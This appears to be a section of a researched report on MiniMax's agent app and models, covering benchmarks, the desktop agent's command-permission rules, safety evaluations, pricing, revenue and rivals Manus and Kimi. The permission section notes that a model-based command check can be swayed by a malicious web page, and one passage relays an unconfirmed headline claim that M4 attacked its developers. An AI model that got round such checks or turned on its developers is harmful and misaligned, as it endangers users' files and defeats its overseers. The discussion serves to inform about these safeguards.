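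In MiniMax's own comparison, M4 beats every open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks. According to a PyTorchKR summary of the M4 technical report, some of the test conditions were uneven. On one coding leaderboard, M4's score came from an automatic grader, while its rivals' scores came from human votes. M3.1 Flash, another MiniMax model, graded two of the finance tests. On FrontierCode-AA, M4 scored 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8.

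These tests of the model also matter for the team. In one demonstration, MiniMax gave M4 an empty folder and 24 hours to write a web browser without using an existing browser engine. According to the Russian security site SecurityLab, M4 made more than 4,000 tool calls, wrote 120,000 lines of code and got full marks on Acid3, a compatibility test. A model that can work for that long has less need of a Leader to stop it from pausing after three edits, though it may still need a separate check on its work. MiniMax wrote in May that stronger models might one day let it shrink the Team Engine to almost nothing. It is not yet clear whether a team is still worth its cost with M4.

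### Permission to act

The desktop agent can delete files and run commands on the user's computer, so MiniMax needed rules for when the agent should ask first. MiniMax changed these rules repeatedly in the weeks after the May rebuild.

On 16 May the app began sorting commands into three groups: allow, confirm and block. It fast-tracked more than 90 common commands, because constant prompts teach people to click "yes" without reading. Three days later MiniMax added two lists of risky commands. The app immediately blocks commands on the "hard" list. For those on the "soft" list, a language model reviews the context, and if the user has to confirm, the permission card shows why. The same update added detection of disk erasure and reverse shells, which let an outsider control a computer remotely.

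| Situation | The app's response by early July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common command on the fast track | Runs without a prompt |
| Medium-risk command | A model reviews it in context |
| High-risk command | Blocked immediately |
| Reading a file outside the workspace | Reviewed under the user's chosen permission mode |
| Deleting a file on Windows | Goes to the Recycle Bin |
| Command from a chat app | The app checks the sender and blocks messages from outside one-to-one chats |

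A check that uses a fixed list catches only what its makers thought of, and it can miss a dangerous command inside a longer one. MiniMax corrected the handling of compound commands on 23 May. A check that uses a model can recognise an unfamiliar danger, but it can also misjudge one, especially if a malicious web page has influenced the text the model is reading.

On 19 May MiniMax let the agent read the user's home directory without asking, to reduce permission prompts. This was risky because that folder usually holds personal documents and sometimes passwords or access keys. On 8 June the company made reads outside the workspace subject to review.

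The 8 June notes also record a more serious fault. On Windows, mavis-trash could follow a junction (a link from one folder to another) and delete the data in the linked folder. MiniMax fixed the fault and later strengthened the tool, but did not say whether anyone had lost files.

The chat checks came in the same version as the team switch. Without them, anyone who can message the agent might be able to give orders to the owner's computer. Individual plugins can opt out of the checks. That version also disabled Computer Use, which lets the agent operate other programs on the desktop. MiniMax cited compatibility and user experience, not safety, and said it planned to bring the feature back.

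The July rebuild came after all of these changes, and it is unclear whether every rule still applies or whether Computer Use has fully returned. MiniMax promised browser control for July and added the confirmation rule for the built-in browser that month.

### Safety evaluations of the new models

The AI Agent Index had found no published safety evaluations for the 2025 product, and little has changed with the newer models. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy M3. MiniMax's launch post for M3.1 Flash promotes the model's cybersecurity skills. It reports a score of 82 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, and includes praise from the company's own experts for the model's penetration testing, but it gives no results on whether the model refuses harmful requests.

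MiniMax became more cautious with M4. It reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and plans a separate Cyber edition for approved research institutions, according to TrustList's listing. SecurityLab reports that the model's abilities in testing were dangerous enough to force the restriction. In its headline, SecurityLab also claims that M4 attacked its developers, but the headline alone isn't enough to establish what happened.

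MiniMax is withholding M4's weights until it completes internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to do within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Being stricter about weights makes sense because a company can restrict a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. However, M4 was already running in MiniMax Code before those evaluations were finished. Even a good result would cover only part of the risk to desktop users, because a model that refuses to write malware can still delete the wrong folder.

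## Prices, usage and competition with Manus and Kimi

MiniMax first sold its agent through monthly plans that included credits, and users who ran out could top up. The price line in the AI Agent Index entry is garbled, but it most likely means a free tier, a Basic plan at $19 a month and a Pro plan at $69. In its prospectus, MiniMax reports $552,000 from agent subscriptions and $204,000 from top-ups in the first nine months of 2025.

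Developers who wanted to use M2 in their own programming tools needed a separate subscription, the Coding Plan. It cost $10, $20 or $50 a month for 100, 300 or 1,000 prompts every five hours. The number of prompts is a poor measure of cost, because one prompt may lead to two tool calls and another to 200.

In 2026 MiniMax replaced its Coding Plan with the Token Plan, which it extended to speech, images, video and music. In May the company merged its agent and API subscriptions. By June, MiniMax's *Token Plan* page listed tiers at $20, $50 and $120 a month, the cheapest meant for running three or four agents and the most expensive for six or seven. When M3 launched, MiniMax moved subscribers from the $150 Ultra-hs tier to the new $120 tier at their next renewal and gave them about $60 of extra credits a month.

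New customers now buy the M Plan, which has tiers called Go, Explore and Build. MiniMax does not list their prices in the plan's FAQ, but it offers twelve months for the price of ten. People already on the Token Plan can keep it at the old price.

The M Plan limits text use with a five-hour quota and a weekly quota. Each period starts with the user's first request, and the quota refills completely when the period ends. Long conversations and multi-step tasks use it up faster, so a busy agent team could plausibly exhaust the five-hour quota well before it refills. The user can then wait, upgrade or pay with credits, which cost a dollar per thousand and last a year. MiniMax does not currently support downgrades.

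### What a task costs

Credits follow MiniMax's API prices, so those prices are the best guide to what a task costs. Consider a task with 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. The input is so much larger because the model receives the conversation again at every step: forty steps with an average of 50,000 tokens each already make 2 million. The cost is

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

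with both prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, launch promotion | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.72 |
| M3, list price | $0.60 | $2.40 | $1.44 |
| M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.36 |
| M4 | $0.80 | $3.10 | $1.91 |

The often-quoted M3 price was a launch offer at half the list price, according to WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models. It is unclear whether the offer still applies. M3 has a separate rate for requests with more than 512,000 input tokens, but it would not apply to the forty-step task because each request is much shorter. MiniMax charges 1.5 times the standard rate for priority access to M3.

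All four results assume that the user pays full price for every input token. But much of an agent's input repeats the previous request, and MiniMax charges far less for text it has cached. If 90 percent of the input came from the cache, the task would cost about 12 cents on M3.1 Flash and 56 cents on M4.

MiniMax advertises M3.1 Flash as 70 percent cheaper, referring to the overall cost of agentic tasks compared with the model's predecessor, presumably M3, rather than the price per token. On the fixed task above, Flash costs 50 percent less than M3 at M3's promotional price and 75 percent less at its list price. To save 70 percent against the promotional price, Flash would have to finish the same work with about 40 percent fewer tokens, whereas against the list price it could use 20 percent more tokens and still save 70 percent. MiniMax does not say in its launch post which price it used.

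M4 costs over five times as much per token as Flash. IT之家's *MiniMax 旗舰模型 M4 首发上线 MiniMax Code* (2026) reports that the model launched first in MiniMax Code, on 3 December. It is also available through the M Plan, where models use up the quota at different rates, so M4 will probably exhaust it sooner than Flash. The higher price is hard to justify for simple jobs, but M4 may be cheaper on a difficult job if Flash would need several attempts.

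### How many people use the agent

The prospectus has the latest known figures for the assistant and agent on their own. They end in September 2025, just over three months after the agent's launch.

In the first nine months of that year the product earned $756,000, or 1.4 percent of the company's revenue, from 10,300 paying users. That is about $73 each, or nearly four months of the $19 plan. The product averaged 1.43 million monthly users, so fewer than one in a hundred paid. The share paying in any given month was probably lower still, because MiniMax counts anyone who made a payment at any point in the nine months. Hailuo AI (video) had 30 times as many paying users in the same period.

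MiniMax gives only a combined revenue figure for its AI-native products in the financial review of its 2025 annual report, and press coverage of its results for the first half of 2026 does the same. These figures don't show how many people use MiniMax Code or pay for it.

MiniMax's total user count doesn't show how many people use the agent. The company reported 236 million cumulative users at the end of 2025, and the total has since passed 300 million. Of the 212 million it had by September 2025, the companion apps Talkie and Xingye accounted for 147 million and the video service for 42 million. The assistant and agent had 19 million, or 9 percent, and most of those users had signed up before 2025, before the agent was available.

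The shared subscription makes the agent's users even harder to count, because someone can buy the M Plan to use MiniMax's models in another company's tool and never open MiniMax Code. It is also unclear whether the company books M Plan revenue under AI-native products or under its open platform, which sells model access to developers.

### From apps to the API

MiniMax earned most of its revenue from its own apps until the first half of 2026, when its open platform and other business services brought in more.

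| Period | AI-native products | Share of revenue | Open platform and business services | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $21.8 million | 71.4% | $8.7 million | 28.6% |
| January to September 2025 | $38.0 million | 71.1% | $15.4 million | 28.9% |
| All of 2025 | $53.1 million | 67.2% | $26.0 million | 32.8% |
| January to June 2026 | $42.6 million | 36.6% | $73.9 million | 63.4% |

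Revenue from the apps doubled from the first half of 2025, while open-platform revenue grew eightfold, according to TechNode's *MiniMax’s enterprise AI and open-platform revenue jumps 703% in H1* (2026). The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* links that growth to a rise in paying users. Low prices leave the company with a thin margin. Gross profit was $20.8 million, about 18% of revenue, compared with 25% in 2025 as a whole.

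The figure most often quoted for MiniMax's recent growth is annual recurring revenue (ARR) of more than $800 million in August 2026. ARR scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, so $800 million means about $67 million a month. The August figure covers the whole company, and there is no separate figure for the agent. Sacra, an investor research site, presents it as its own estimate. It follows $400 million in April and a company figure of more than $150 million in February.

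These numbers are hard to reconcile with MiniMax's reported revenue. At April's rate, the company would have earned $100 million from April to June alone. It reported $116.6 million for the entire half-year, which leaves less than $17 million for the first quarter, about half of what the earlier ARR figures imply. Accounting may explain part of the gap, because MiniMax spreads subscription income over the term and books credits only when customers use them. The April figure could also reflect a few unusually good weeks. Either way, MiniMax should not be expected to report $800 million in revenue for 2026.

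### Manus

Manus launched in March 2025, three months before MiniMax Agent, and does similar work, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and moved the business to Singapore in the summer of 2025.

Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Beijing then blocked the deal on national security grounds, and Meta had to give the company up (ChinaTechNews.com, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Tencent, which has also backed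 MiniMax, took part. The company was reportedly valued at $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026).

The separation also affected customers. In August, Manus told some of them to back up their data within two weeks because it was about to delete everything they had created since the Meta purchase. Users of MiniMax's web agent run a similar risk, as does anyone who keeps work on a hosted agent.

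Manus became popular without a leading model of its own. 钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* reports that Manus paid Anthropic about $2 for an average task in 2025. That was Manus's cost, not the customer's price, and the tasks may have been quite unlike the one in the table above. Because MiniMax owns its model, it can lower its model costs by redesigning it, while Manus has to use fewer tokens or find a cheaper supplier. But Manus can switch whenever another company releases a better model.

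Manus 2.0, released on 28 September 2026, has a new framework called Cascade for managing context and tool calls. In one test configuration, Manus measured 23 percent lower token use and 32 percent lower running costs than with the previous system. Events such as a new email or a change in advertising data can now start a task, whereas earlier versions relied on a schedule.

Manus's ARR was about $400 million at the end of June, up from just over $100 million before the Meta purchase. But Meta had put the agent in front of more than 10 million advertisers during those months, so Manus may lose some of that added revenue now that the companies have separated.

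### Kimi

Kimi is the assistant of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that, like MiniMax, trains its own models and releases many of them with open weights. Moonshot's main models in 2025 were K2 and K2 Thinking. K3 followed in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot promised to release on 4 November.

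Moonshot now sells agents for much the same jobs as MiniMax does. Kimi Code is for programmers, and Kimi Claw is a hosted agent that runs around the clock. Kimi Work, which organises files, works across websites and helps with financial research, is probably the closest match for MiniMax's desktop app. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Work* page advertises it "with 300 agents", while MiniMax is more cautious about adding agents to a job.

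K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listing on TrustList, a software directory. The 2-million-token task would cost $5.00 at those prices, compared with $1.91 on M4. With 90 percent of the input cached, it would cost about $1.76 on K3.1 Pro and $0.56 on M4.

MiniMax attributes part of its cost advantage to M4's design. It reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300, when both produce 100 tokens per second. The Kimi measurements come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the comparison does not come from a single test under the same conditions.

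### How the three agents compare

In 2025 MiniMax Agent and Manus differed most clearly in their models. MiniMax Agent was a closed platform but ran on MiniMax's open-weight M2, while Manus depended on outside suppliers for its models. Both ran tasks in the cloud, and Manus created a temporary machine for each task and destroyed it when the conversation ended. Since then MiniMax, Manus and Kimi have all moved towards agents that work for longer and in groups.

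| | MiniMax Code | Manus | Kimi Work and Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | MiniMax's own | Outside models, including Anthropic's in 2025 | Moonshot's own |
| Weights | Open for M3; promised for M4 | Up to the model's supplier | Open for K3; promised for K3.1 Pro |
| Where tasks run | User's computer, with some cloud projects | A permanent cloud computer, since April 2026 | User's computer; Kimi Claw is hosted |
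| Several agents at once | A Leader, Workers and Verifiers | Cue, a separate app where agents share a group chat | Agent Swarm |
| Main users | Programmers and office workers | General users and small businesses; advertisers under Meta | Office and finance workers; programmers |
| API price of the top model, input and output | $0.80 and $3.10 | No comparable figure | $2 and $10 |

Cue gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. One agent might look for a venue while another collects information and a third writes the proposal. Manus treats the agents as colleagues with separate identities, whereas MiniMax's Team Engine makes its agents follow a fixed cycle of producing and checking work. Cue's approach is more flexible, but the user has to work out which agent should do what, and who is responsible when an agent that has a wallet makes a mistake.

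No published test compares the three agents on the same tasks. *Autonomous Agents Firm Manus AI Regains Independence* (Cross, 2026) reports that Manus scored 86.5 percent on the basic tasks and 57.7 percent on the complex ones in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. MiniMax has published a GAIA result for M2, but on a text-only version of the test, so comparing the two would be misleading. Cross also reports complaints about unstable servers and unclear billing at Manus, which GAIA does not measure.

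The models behind MiniMax Code and Kimi are easier to compare. On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, eight points more than MiniMax's M4, and it also leads M4 on Terminal-Bench. An investor news service reports that M4 now matches Kimi K3.1 on a coding benchmark and a finance index. Kimi's model therefore appears stronger overall, though its lead is smaller or absent in some kinds of work, and it costs more than twice as much. These tests cover only the models, and a good agent can get more out of a slightly weaker one.

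### Claude Code and other coding agents

Since the renaming in May, MiniMax Code has also competed directly with programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Anthropic includes Claude Code in its $100-a-month Max plan. In June MiniMax's tiers cost between $20 and $120 a month, but the fees are a poor guide to value because the two companies' quotas allow different amounts of work.

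The competition is also less direct than it looks. An M Plan key works in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so MiniMax can earn money from programmers who prefer to run its models, such as M3.1 Flash, in a rival's tool. The open-source terminal version of MiniMax Code also accepts other companies' models.
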